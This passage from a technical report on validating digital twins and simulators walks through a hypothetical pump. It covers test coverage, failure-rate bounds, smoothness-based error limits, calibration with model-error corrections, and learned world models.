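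A list of settings also leaves out transients, such as start-up or a dip in the supply voltage. In *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, a survey of about 200 studies, Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) call a set of conditions steady if the signals' statistics stay constant over time within each condition, and unsteady otherwise. A pump that speeds up from 900 to 1,500 revolutions per minute passes through 1,200 on the way, but its readings at that moment differ from those of a pump that has run at 1,200 for an hour. Five speeds allow 20 changes from one speed to another, and each change can happen quickly or slowly.

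The engineers should also write down which decisions depend on the network. If an alarm only adds the pump to Friday's inspection list, a false alarm lasting a few seconds during start-up does little harm. But if an alarm stops the pump automatically, the same false alarm could keep the pump from ever starting, so start-up needs its own tests.

### Conditions of use and conditions already checked

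Mertens and Denil (2025) explain in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* that anyone who uses a twin outside its validity range has to validate it again. The engineers in the hypothetical pump example should therefore record two ranges side by side. They have compared the twin with the healthy pump over part of each variable's range.

| Variable | Operating range | Range of the comparisons | Share |
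|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (revolutions per minute) | 900 to 1,500 | 900 to 1,200 | 50% |
| Load (rated flow) | 40 to 100% | 60 to 80% | 33% |
| Fluid temperature | 5 to 70 °C | 15 to 30 °C | 23% |
| Supply voltage | Within 10% of nominal | Within 2% of nominal | 20% |
| Wear (hours since overhaul) | 0 to 20,000 | 0 to 6,000 | 30% |
| Sensor age | 0 to 6 years | 0 to 2 years | 33% |

The comparisons cover at least a fifth of each variable's range, but because these shares multiply, together they cover only about one part in 1,300 of the six-dimensional range. This fraction doesn't account for how much time the pump spends in each part of the range. The pump may spend most of its operating time in the small part the engineers have checked, but it will leave that part if the factory raises production.

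At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Engineering* (2024), Charles Farrar of Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that confidence in a twin may vary even within the range of conditions where it has been checked. For instance, errors in two parameters may cancel out at one speed but not at another. Devin Francom, also of Los Alamos, told the workshop that using a twin from one regime to make predictions in another is particularly difficult. More operating records may not help, because they cover only the conditions in which the machine happened to run. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) observes that planned tests can cover the regimes of interest systematically.

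### Counting the conditions

Suppose the engineers plan to test each variable at five levels. Six variables give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and testing each one in all four health states takes 62,500 tests. At an hour per test, running day and night, that takes a little over seven years. Excluding flows that are impossible at a given speed shortens this only modestly. With speeds at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100% of the maximum and flows at 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100% of the rated value, 17 of the 25 speed-flow pairs can occur, which leaves 42,500 tests, or nearly five years.

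An hour per test is also optimistic. Engineers can change the speed in seconds, but a freshly overhauled pump needs 2.3 years of continuous running to reach 20,000 hours of wear. The full programme would take about three times as long as the interval between overhauls, so the pump would keep changing during the tests.

Stefani and colleagues did a similar count for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing its five variables into bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by leaving out the previous advice to the pilot and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. Applying physical limits and a rule about aircraft that are moving apart left 76,416. For example, two aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height can't come within 100 feet of each other in ten seconds if they close the gap at no more than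 3,200 feet per minute. The team's existing simulation data, 1.97 million rows not designed for coverage, included 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%.

Most of this reduction came from the two simplifications, not from physics. Covering all 76,416 combinations would still provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft. Leaving out aircraft that are already moving apart is also debatable, since wrong advice could turn them back towards each other. A combination counts as covered after a single test, which, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, does not establish that the system behaves correctly there.

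### Ways to choose fewer tests

NIST, the US standards institute, calls testing every combination of inputs "nearly always intractable". One alternative is an orthogonal array, a table of tests in which every combination of levels for any t variables appears equally often. The number t is called the array's strength (Lin and Stufken, 2025, *Orthogonal Arrays*).

For the pump, an array of strength two needs only 25 rows. The engineers number the levels of each variable from 0 to 4 and list all 25 pairs of a speed level a and a flow level b. They set the other four variables to the remainders when a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b are divided by 5. With a = 1 and b = 3, the six levels are 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 and 3. For any two variables, each of the 25 pairs of levels then appears in exactly one row. Testing every row in each of four health states takes 100 tests, or just over four days. Eight of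 the rows require a flow that the pump can't deliver, so the engineers have to replace them and check which other pairs of levels this removes.

The array works well if no more than two variables matter at once. Its 25 rows contain only a fifth of the possible combinations of any three variables. If the network fails only when a worn pump runs fast on hot water, these tests will probably miss the failure. Conventionally designed test suites also cover a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of variables in each combination grows. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* include a suite for spacecraft control that covered 94% of two-way combinations but only 54% of five-way ones.

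Space-filling designs spread tests through the range without fixed levels. In the best-known design, Latin hypercube sampling, engineers divide each variable's range into as many slices as they have tests and place exactly one test in each slice. A hundred tests then cover 100 different speeds and 100 different temperatures, compared with five of each in the grid. Lin and Stufken give a formula for how much this helps when engineers estimate an average. Roughly, the method removes the sampling variance that comes from each variable's separate effect. If separate effects account for 60% of the variation in the network's error, 100 tests estimate the average error about as precisely as 250 random ones. The method helps much less with effects that appear only when variables combine.

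Engineers can also draw conditions at random in proportion to how often they occur in service. This directly estimates how often the network will fail, but few of the tests cover rare conditions. Boundary tests focus on rare conditions but don't provide that estimate. The pump's range has 64 corners, where every variable is at its minimum or maximum. Sixteen of them combine the lowest speed with full flow and can't occur, so the other 48 take 192 tests, or eight days. Extremes are often difficult for a network, but boundary tests would miss a resonance in the middle of the speed range.

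In an automated search, a program varies the conditions in a simulator and looks for failures. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions DriveFuzz, which alters driving scenarios and checks each simulated drive for dangerous behaviour. At the National Academies' workshop, Pamela Kobryn of the US Air Force Research Laboratory said that using simulations to choose test conditions could reduce the number of physical tests. But a search in the pump's twin may find failures that exist only in the twin, and it can't find failures caused by physics the twin leaves out. Engineers should treat each failure it finds as a candidate for a real test. They can't use the proportion of simulated runs that fail as a failure rate, because the program was looking for failures.

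Tian and colleagues also compared several methods of choosing tests in simulation, giving each method the same number of tests. They introduced faults into robot tasks, for example by delaying commands or making an arm release an object too early. Their systematic method tried all 74 admissible combinations of task, control program and type of fault, and produced valid evidence for 63. Its advantage over a random choice of valid tests was broader coverage, since both exposed the robots to safety challenges at about the same rate.

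The pump's engineers would do best to combine methods. With 300 hours available, they might spend 100 on the orthogonal array, 50 on boundary cases and failures found by search, and 150 on conditions drawn at random in proportion to use. Only the 150 random tests would support a statistical upper limit on the failure rate in service. If all 150 succeeded, that limit would be about 2% with 95% confidence. Spending all 300 hours on random tests would halve the limit if every test succeeded.

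### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose the network fails in a fraction p of the conditions it meets, weighted by how often each one occurs. The chance that n independent random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, engineers find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

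After 300 tests without a failure, testers can put the failure rate below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 straight successes less than 5% of the time. For n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate that is common in safety work. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before testing, the average estimate after testing is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of tests plus two. For the pump, that is 1/302, or 0.33%. This avoids reporting a failure rate of zero, but it is an average, not an upper limit.

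Suppose that hot water and a sudden rise in speed coincide 0.1% of the time, and that the network fails whenever they do. The chance that 300 random tests all miss this condition is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. These failures are consistent with the 1% limit because they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But the condition lasts almost nine hours in a year of continuous running, and those may be the hours when the pump cavitates.

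The engineers would need 2,995 random tests for a 95% chance of meeting the condition even once. If they tested it deliberately, 30 tests without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that condition is below 10%. But someone must first suspect that the condition matters.

The 1% limit also depends on how the engineers carry out the tests. Three hundred one-second windows from a single five-minute run aren't 300 independent tests, because the pump barely changes in five minutes. The mix of conditions must match future use, so the limit may no longer hold if the factory raises production and the pump spends more time at high speed.

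The engineers must also recognize every failure. Tian and colleagues recorded 82 valid runs in which a simulated robot completed its task despite violating a safety rule. A test that checked only whether the robot finished its task would have counted all 82 as successes.

Confirming a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant probability of failure per input and noted that a changing probability would make the problem harder. A simulator that runs faster than real time can shorten the wait, but the resulting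 limit on the failure rate applies to the network's behaviour in the simulator.

### Conditions that engineers cannot produce

Even with a larger budget, engineers could not test every condition. Some tests could wreck the equipment, such as fully closing a pump's inlet valve, which Bruinsma and colleagues avoided. Other tests are ruled out by policy. The United States suspended nuclear weapons tests in 1992, and Farrar told the National Academies' workshop that the ban on system-level tests, together with more investment in computing and validation, enabled the first advances in digital twin technology at Los Alamos. Engineers may therefore depend most on simulation where they have the least data to check it. Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan added that models often aren't set up to handle rare events. Engineers can test close to a dangerous state, for example by closing the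 valve in stages to 70%, but they must extrapolate over the last 30%, where the pump may begin to cavitate.

Equipment also changes after the tests. Mertens and Denil list wear, maintenance and user error among the causes. Results from a new pump may not apply once the pump has worn, and a replacement impeller of a different design may make even recent tests irrelevant. Engineers can fit worn parts from older pumps to test high wear sooner, but those parts wore down under other loads. Devin Harris of the University of Virginia, who studies large infrastructure such as bridges, told the workshop that tracking the effects of ageing in structures in use is still difficult.

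Some variables are missing from the list. The pump's vibration may depend on air dissolved in the water or on a loose foundation bolt, and nobody at the factory records either, so two tests with the same six settings could give different results. Laboratory bench tests hold many such variables fixed without anyone noticing. Random tests during normal service let them vary as usual, which is a good reason to run some tests in the factory even when the bench is cheaper. But a month of tests is too short to capture much of a slow change, such as a bolt loosening over several years.

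### Using smoothness to cover the gaps

Neighbouring operating conditions usually behave alike, so the number of untested combinations can overstate the problem. If the twin's predicted vibration is wrong by 0.2 millimetres per second at 1,200 revolutions per minute, it is unlikely to be wrong by 5 at 1,201. If engineers know how quickly the mismatch can change between conditions, they can use a finite number of tests to put an upper bound on it across the operating range.

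Mathematicians express this as a Lipschitz condition. If g(x) is the size of the mismatch at speed x, there is a constant L such that

$$|g(x)-g(y)| \le L\,|x-y| \quad \text{for all speeds } x \text{ and } y.$$

Suppose the pump's engineers use physical reasoning to set L at 0.002 millimetres per second for each revolution per minute (rpm). With the other variables fixed, they measure the mismatch at 900, 1,050, 1,200, 1,350 and 1,500 rpm and find 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 millimetres per second. Every speed in the range is within 75 rpm of a test, so the mismatch can't exceed 0.30 + 0.002 × 75 = 0.45 anywhere. Using the tests on both sides of each speed lowers this limit to 0.40, reached at 1,250 rpm. If the engineers also know that a mismatch of up to 0.5 never changes the network's diagnosis, five tests are enough for this variable.

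Real readings are noisy, so the limit needs a further allowance. Suppose the readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the engineers average 100 independent readings at each speed. The chance that an average is wrong by more than 0.1 is then at most 0.2²/(0.1² × 100), or 4%, by Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Adding 0.1 to the simpler limit gives 0.55, which exceeds the network's tolerance of 0.5. With five speeds, the chance that at least one average is wrong by more than 0.1 could be as high as 20%. More readings would reduce both figures.

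### The simulation-gap functions of 2026

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, apply this reasoning to robot control. An earlier method, in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), described the gap between a system and its model by a single number that holds with a minimum probability. A simulation-gap function instead gives a limit for each state x, such as a robot's position and direction, and each command u. The 2026 method compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed, noisy simulator in five steps:

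1. Choose sample states so that every state in the range lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. For each sample state and command, calculate the next state with the simple model. Run the simulator many times from the same start and average the results.
3. Fit a function of x and u that is at least as large as the measured gap at every sample, plus an allowance δ₁ for noise in the averages. Make its highest value as small as possible.
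4. Estimate how quickly the simple model, the simulator's average and the fitted function can change from one state to the next, and add the three rates to get L.
5. Add Lε for the states between samples, and a second noise allowance, δ₂.

The resulting limit is

$$\gamma(x,u) = \text{fitted function}(x,u) + L\varepsilon + \delta_2.$$

The team tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs when it used a controller that ignored noise, based on Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs with the new controller.

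This is a good result for the controller, but the limit itself is very loose. For the robot's position it is about 0.112 metres per step, about 11 times the 0.01 metres the robot can move in a 0.01-second step at its top speed of 1 metre per second. The limit also applies to the simulator's average behaviour, not to individual runs. Both sides of the comparison are computer models, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

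The guarantee's stated probability of 95.95% is also doubtful, because the variances and noise allowances they list give only about 57% in their own formula. The proof also limits the chance of a bad average at only one sample state and command, whereas the guarantee requires good averages at all of them together. The chance of at least one bad average grows with the number of samples, as it did with the pump's five speeds.

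A more flexible fitted function doesn't necessarily give a tighter limit. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network for the fit and ignored noise. For a wheeled robot, the fitted gap in one direction was at most 0.11 metres. But the network's output could change quickly between sampled states, and allowing for that alone added about 0.17 metres to the limit.

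### Where smoothness fails and what it costs

Some physical changes are abrupt. Water begins to form vapour bubbles when its pressure falls below a threshold, so the mismatch may jump there if the twin's threshold is wrong. It may also jump when parts come into contact, for example when a worn impeller starts to rub against the pump's casing. A sudden fault, such as a broken wire, can change the readings from one second to the next with no change in speed or load. Engineers can divide the range at a threshold and calculate a separate limit on each side, but only if they know where the real threshold is.

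Even a smooth mismatch can change faster than expected. Suppose a narrow resonance in the pipework adds 1.5 millimetres per second to the mismatch at 1,275 revolutions and fades to nothing within 20 revolutions on either side. The five measurements stay the same, but the mismatch at 1,275 is more than three times the limit of 0.45. The true L is at least 0.07, not 0.002. With an L of 0.075, the engineers would need a test every 4 revolutions to keep the same margin, or 151 tests instead of five.

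Slopes between measured points can only set a minimum for L, although Sangeerth and colleagues say the smoothness assumption isn't restrictive because engineers can estimate the rates from data. The steepest slope between the pump's five measurements is 0.001 per revolution, half the value the engineers assumed and far below the true one. To set a maximum, engineers need information about the physics, such as a survey of the pipework's resonances.

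The number of tests needed also rises steeply with the number of variables. Suppose each of the pump's six variables can change the mismatch as much as speed does, and the engineers test five levels of each. The allowance between tests grows from 0.15 to as much as 0.90, because all six variables can lie halfway between tested levels at once. Reducing it to 0.15 again requires a grid six times as fine, with 25 levels per variable and more than 244 million combinations.

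Simulation makes it easier to run many tests, but covering every operating condition can still take too many. Covering the TurtleBot's three state variables at the stated ε of 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million sample states. Testing 441 commands in each state, with 1,000 repetitions per command, would take more than two trillion simulator runs. The team reports collecting its data in 8.7 hours, so it presumably sampled fewer states or reused results for equivalent positions.

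Smoothness is therefore most useful for one or two variables at a time, in a part of the range without abrupt changes. Where that isn't enough, the pump's engineers can narrow the range in which they use the network, for example by ignoring its output above 1,200 revolutions until they have tested it there.

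## Calibrating the twin with real measurements

The tests the pump's engineers chose can also supply measurements for calibrating the twin. After calibration, the twin can match these measurements closely and still be wrong. Errors in its parameter values can cancel each other out, and a flexible twin can fit the measurements even if it leaves out some of the physics.

### Working back from readings to parameters

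Calibration is an inverse problem because engineers start with the readings and work back to the parameters. In the simplest version, they look for the parameters θ that minimize the total squared difference between the real readings z and the simulated readings f:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i - f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2$$

Here xᵢ is the operating condition of measurement i.

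The faulty pump vibrates at 3.5 millimetres per second, while its twin, which has too little damping, vibrates at 6. Gradient descent calculates how the squared error changes with the damping, then adjusts the damping to reduce the error. If simulated vibration is inversely proportional to damping and the step size is suitable, the first step raises the damping by 30% and lowers the simulated vibration to 4.6. The steps then get smaller, and the damping converges to 71% above its original value, where simulation and measurement agree.

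For a twin with 1,000 parameters, estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time takes 1,001 simulator runs per step. A differentiable simulator calculates the whole gradient along with its output. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for ray tracers, programs that follow radio waves as they bounce off buildings. A network operator sets up a few test transmitters and receivers and measures how the signal changes between them. Gradient descent then adjusts the electrical properties of the simulated walls until the twin reproduces the measurements.

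Least squares gives a single best value for each parameter. Bayesian fitting gives a probability for every possible value:

$$p(\theta\mid z)\propto p(z\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The prior, p(θ), describes what engineers believed before measuring, and p(z | θ) is how probable the readings would be if θ were right. Suppose the engineers consider three damping values equally likely: 1.5, 1.71 and 2 times the twin's original value. These give vibrations of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0. After one reading of 3.5, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, the middle value has a probability of 45% and the others 27% each. If four independent readings average 3.5, the middle value's probability rises to 79%. Engineers can then train the network on a range of plausible twins instead of one.

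### Parameters that compensate for each other

Suppose the friction torque in the pump is a × speed + b × load, in convenient units, and the true values are a = 1 and b = 1. The load is twice the speed in every record the engineers have. A fit with a = 3 and b = 0 matches all the records exactly.

| Speed | Load | In the records? | Real torque | Torque with a = 3, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
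| 2 | 4 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | No | 7 | 3 |

If torque is a × speed + b × load and the load is always twice the speed, the torque is (a + 2b) × speed. We can therefore learn from the records only that a + 2b = 3, and more records of the same kind wouldn't separate a from b. Testing on held-out records wouldn't reveal an error in the two coefficients, because the load is twice the speed in those records too. A Bayesian fit would at least show that many pairs of values are possible. If neither coefficient can be negative, b can be anything from 0 to 1.5, and the predicted torque at speed 1 and load 6 ranges from 3 to 9.

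One measurement at speed 1 and load 6 gives a + 6b = 7, which together with a + 2b = 3 leaves only a = 1 and b = 1. The new condition should be far from the old pattern because real readings are noisy. If each torque reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, comparing loads of 2 and 2.2 at the same speed estimates b with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is nearly useless. Comparing loads of 2 and 6 reduces that to 0.035.

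Records from a centrifugal pump are prone to this problem because flow rises with speed in normal service. The engineers can separate the two by holding speed constant and partly closing the outlet valve. The orthogonal array from their test plan also helps, since it combines each speed with several flows.

Sometimes engineers need to measure a different quantity rather than collect more of the same data. Gu and Yan (2026) point out in *FoLaSim* that multiplying a mechanism's inertia, damping and potential energy by the same factor leaves its free motion unchanged. An arm twice as heavy, with twice the damping, swings the same way when released, so engineers can't determine its mass from video of the swing, however long the recording. The same motor torque, however, accelerates the heavier arm only half as much.

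A good controller also makes physical parameters harder to estimate from motion, because it keeps the machine close to the commanded motion whatever the load. Gu and Yan show that as the controller's gain rises, the motion's information about the physics falls with the square of the gain, while the information in the motor's effort levels off. On a real arm, they found that an added payload showed up in the effort but not in the motion. The pump's speed controller likewise holds 1,200 revolutions per minute whether friction is high or low, so the engineers should record motor current as well as speed.

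Compensating parameters are harmless as long as the twin's task doesn't depend on their individual values. Ruah, Simeone and colleagues (2023) found in *Calibrating Wireless Ray Tracing for Digital Twinning using Local Phase Error Estimates* that, in a simulated radio network, several combinations of a wall's permittivity and conductivity, two electrical properties, gave the same received power. An operator who needs only the received power can use any of these combinations. The pump's engineers need the individual values because they simulate faults by changing parameters. If b is zero in the twin, doubling it to simulate a fault has no effect.

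### Measuring parts on their own

Bench tests can establish a parameter's value before calibration adjusts it to compensate for an error in another parameter. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small robots from plastic building bricks, motors and 3D-printed parts to cross obstacles. People built the designs that passed in simulation. When the simulator was based on public data about the parts, 15 designs passed, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries.

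An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then asked for simple measurements, such as tilting the course boards to test grip and loading a joint with bricks until it failed. A friction pin turned out to hold a torque of 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. The agent compared films of real runs with simulations of them, fitted more parameters and added missing effects, such as slipping gears and joints that peel apart under load. The revised simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 runs, including 9 of the 10 in a validation set.

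The revised simulator did less well on new designs. Only 66% of those that passed in it crossed the real course, even though each robot needed only one success in up to three tries. Part of the reason is that the agent had fitted the simulator to 28 of the 38 runs and kept only changes that also held on the other 10, so none of the runs was an independent test. The design agents were also searching for robots that passed in the simulator, which favours designs that benefit from its remaining errors. Going from none to two-thirds is still a large improvement, although the comparison is rough because the designs were different. When the agents watched films of their failures and redesigned the robots, the share that crossed at the two easier levels rose from 73% to 93%.

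### Model error and the Kennedy–O'Hagan correction

Many of the improvements in RoboBuilder came from adding missing physics, which no choice of parameters could have replaced. The simulated arms in *FactoryNet* have a gap of this kind, since a simplified controller stands in for the manufacturers' own software. Engineers don't always know what is missing, however. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a general remedy, which adds a correction to the simulator's output:

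$$z_i = f(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here δ is the model error in operating condition xᵢ, and ε is measurement noise. The method gives δ a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions that usually favours smooth ones, instead of a specific formula. The uncertainty in the fitted correction is fairly small near the measurements and grows away from them. The method estimates θ and δ together.

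Smyl (2025) explains in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* that a fit without the model-error term δ distorts the parameters to make up for errors in the equations. Suppose a pump's real friction torque equals its speed plus a constant 0.6 from a seal, but the twin's equation is a × speed. At speeds of 1, 2 and 3, the real torques are 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. The best fit is a = 1.26, which predicts a torque of 7.5 at speed 6, but the real torque is 6.6.

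Adding a correction removes the error at the measured speeds, but more than one combination of a and the correction does this. If a = 1, the correction is 0.6 at all three speeds. If a = 1.2, it is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Far from the data, a correction modelled as a Gaussian process with a mean of zero fades to zero, so at speed 6 the two versions predict 6.0 and 7.2, and both are wrong. O'Hagan's lecture *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) uses a similar straight-line model, in which adding a correction greatly changes the estimate of the slope.

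According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), engineers cannot separate the correction from the parameters without assumptions about the form of the model error. Those assumptions can keep influencing the parameter estimates no matter how much data engineers collect. Many specialists still consider the Kennedy-O'Hagan method a gold standard for predictions between measured conditions. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) found that the method can give unreasonable parameter values but predict the physical response more reliably.

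That is somewhat reassuring if the twin only has to describe a healthy pump between 900 and 1,200 revolutions, but less so if it has to generate training data for faults. A correction learned from healthy recordings describes the twin's error for a healthy pump, and that error may be quite different once the pump cavitates.

Extra knowledge can narrow the choice. Smyl recommends fitting several outputs or operating conditions at once and restricting the form of the correction. If the pump's engineers know that seal friction doesn't depend on speed, they can require δ to be constant. The three measurements then give a = 1 and δ = 0.6, and the prediction at speed 6 is exactly right, but only because the assumption about friction is true.

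*Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a more automatic rule that prevents the correction from reproducing the effect of changing a parameter. Applying such a rule to the three speeds gives a = 1.26 again. This estimate is now unique, but it still isn't the true friction coefficient.

Engineers can also leave the output uncorrected and widen its uncertainty. In one method that Smyl describes, they run a detailed model and a simplified one on the same inputs, then add the average and spread of the differences to the measurement noise. If the sensor noise and model error are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the fit uses a combined standard deviation of 0.5. This makes the fit less overconfident, but it misses any errors that the two models share.

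### The misplaced wall

A correction works best when engineers know where the error enters the simulation. Ruah and colleagues showed this in a 2023 study with a 6 gigahertz radio signal, which has a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, travelling between two walls. An obstacle blocks the direct path, so the receiver picks up two reflections, one from each wall. In the twin, one wall is 2 centimetres out of place.

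That small mistake makes one reflected path longer by 0.48 wavelengths. The two waves reach the real receiver in step and reinforce each other, while in the twin they arrive almost out of step and nearly cancel. If each wave had an amplitude of 1, the real power would be 4 and the simulated power about 0.02. Changing the material changes how strongly the walls reflect, but it can't bring the waves back into step. A method that fits only the power will therefore overestimate the reflectance to reduce this gap.

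The team compared three ways of calibrating the wall material. The first takes the simulated phases, which describe where each wave is in its cycle on arrival, as correct. The second treats every phase as equally likely and compares only power. The third, the team's own, estimates a phase error for each path, corrects the simulated signal, refits the material and repeats.

| Treatment of phase errors | Typical error in received power |
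|---|---|
| Ignored | 25% below 5 megahertz of bandwidth, 79% at 500 |
| All phases equally likely | About 100% below 20 megahertz, 8% at 500 |
| Estimated for each path | 0.2% above 50 megahertz |

Greater bandwidth improves the power-only method because the receiver can then separate the two reflections by arrival time, which requires about 75 megahertz here. It reduces the accuracy of the method that assumes the simulated phases are correct, because a wider signal contains more frequencies at which those phases are wrong.

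The new method also predicted power well in places where the team had taken no measurements. In a model of a London university campus, its error stayed below 1% wherever the transmitter's signal reached. The method that treated the phases as correct had errors of around 100% in most places without line of sight to the transmitter.

These results are strong evidence that modelling the phase errors works when phase errors are the problem. However, all the "real" measurements came from simulations, mostly from the same ray tracer with the wall moved or the phases altered. A real street would add parked cars, window frames and scattering from rough surfaces. In their 2025 review, Ruah and colleagues note that calibration needs a large dataset from one site and that the twin usually needs further adaptation for another site.

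### Adding a learned correction to the physics

Many newer twins use a neural network for the correction. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this when a simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, such as when it treats a flexible object as rigid, because fitting parameters may be ineffective. They cite a network that adds missing aerodynamic forces to a simulation of fast drones, and another that applies corrective forces to a model of a soft robot arm. Other networks change the simulator's input commands instead of its output predictions.

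Choosing the measurements well reduces the effort such a correction takes. In *Learn to Augment Network Simulators Towards Digital Network Twins*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) corrected a simulator of a mobile phone network. Their program repeatedly selected settings predicted to have a large mismatch and take little effort to measure, tested them on the real network and retrained the correction. They report cutting the discrepancy by more than 92%, though on a testbed with one base station and one phone a metre from the antenna.

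A learned correction helps more when the physics model leaves more out. *PhysCoRe* (2026) first fits the material properties of soft objects and then adds a learned correction. The correction reduced the error in the predicted shape by 13% for elastic objects and by 18% for objects that also deform permanently, whose friction and irreversible changes are harder to simulate.

### Outside the fitted conditions

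*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared four ways to predict the temperature of a real miniature greenhouse, a box with a heater and a fan: a physics equation, the same equation plus a learned correction, and a linear model and a neural network that were both learned entirely from data. When the training data covered the test temperatures, the neural network was the most accurate, and the corrected physics model also followed the measurements closely. The physics equation alone did worst in most tests.

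They then trained the models only on data up to 29.7 °C and tested them at up to 33.3 °C. The errors of the learned models and the corrected physics model all rose. The physics equation was about as inaccurate as before because it used no training data. The corrected physics model beat the neural network in some of these tests but not all.

Temperature only partly explained how well the learned models performed. They did worst in a test that went only 0.3 °C above the training range but left the heater off for long periods. They did slightly better in the test that reached 33.3 °C, where the heater and fan switched on and off more often. A temperature range therefore doesn't fully describe where a correction applies, just as a list of steady speeds doesn't cover a pump's start-up.

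The greenhouse is also a hard test for physics models. The equation omits heat loss through the walls, so with the fan off and the heater at full power, it predicts that the air warms by about 33 °C a minute. A better equation would have left less error for the correction to learn.

Other comparisons favour keeping the physics model. *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026) added learned corrections to a formula for the power a ship needs in calm water. At high speeds, where data were sparse, the combined models gave a smoother and more plausible rise in power than purely learned ones. The analysis at these speeds was qualitative, so it doesn't establish how accurate the predictions were.

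In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an AI agent experimented with objects and added missing effects to an ordinary physics simulator. It succeeded in all 25 runs, matching a planner that was given the true physics from the start. In a task with a fan, the agent only had to add a force in one direction. The simulator already handled gravity and contact, so the corrected version also worked when the objects were in new positions. This kind of correction extrapolates well because it describes a physical cause, whereas a network that adjusts the final reading may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data.

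### Simulators learned entirely from data

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next, often as video, and so replaces some or all of the physics simulator. It can learn behaviour that is hard to write as equations, but *Physical AI* warns that such models are reliable mainly within their training conditions. Engineers can usually trace an error in a physics simulator to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting. In a learned model, the error is spread across the network's weights, so they have no single value to correct.

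World models can nevertheless be very good at comparing robot control programs. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tested programs in a video world model and on real robots, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.989. That is useful for choosing the best program, but a high correlation doesn't mean the scores are right. A world model that added 20 percentage points to every success rate would have a correlation of 1. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that video models do overestimate success on tasks in which failure depends on contact. It also cautions that a model can replay recorded runs faithfully and still evaluate a new control program poorly.

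In a harder test, Gu and Yan gave four video models evidence of how a mechanism moved, then changed its physical properties but not its appearance. None of the four adjusted its predictions correctly in these tests, which went beyond the models' training conditions. The models relied more on evidence from mechanisms that looked similar than on evidence from mechanisms with the same physics. A similar failure for a pump would be a world model that predicts the same vibration for new and worn bearings because the casing looks the same.

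Gu and Yan also trained a small model on an arm whose physical properties varied, and it learned to infer them from recent motion and effort. The same model trained on a single set of properties did not use that evidence. Without further training, the model trained on varied properties predicted the motion of a real arm and chose commands that cut the measured cost of three reaching tasks by 23%. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) similarly calibrates a world model from a short clip of an interaction, without labels for mass or friction.

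The pump's engineers have few faults to learn from and want to use the network at speeds where they have no comparisons, so a physics model with measured parameters is the better starting point. They can add a learned correction between 900 and 1,200 revolutions, where they have data to fit it. Above 1,200, they can run the twin with and without the correction. They should measure the real pump at any speed where the correction changes the diagnosis, before relying on that diagnosis.

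## Checking the twin against tests and operating records

After calibration, the pump's engineers can check the twin against planned tests, where they choose the operating conditions, or against records of normal service, where the operators chose them. Records are cheaper and more plentiful, but the operators' reasons for choosing those conditions can make an inaccurate twin appear accurate.

### Planned tests on held-out measurements

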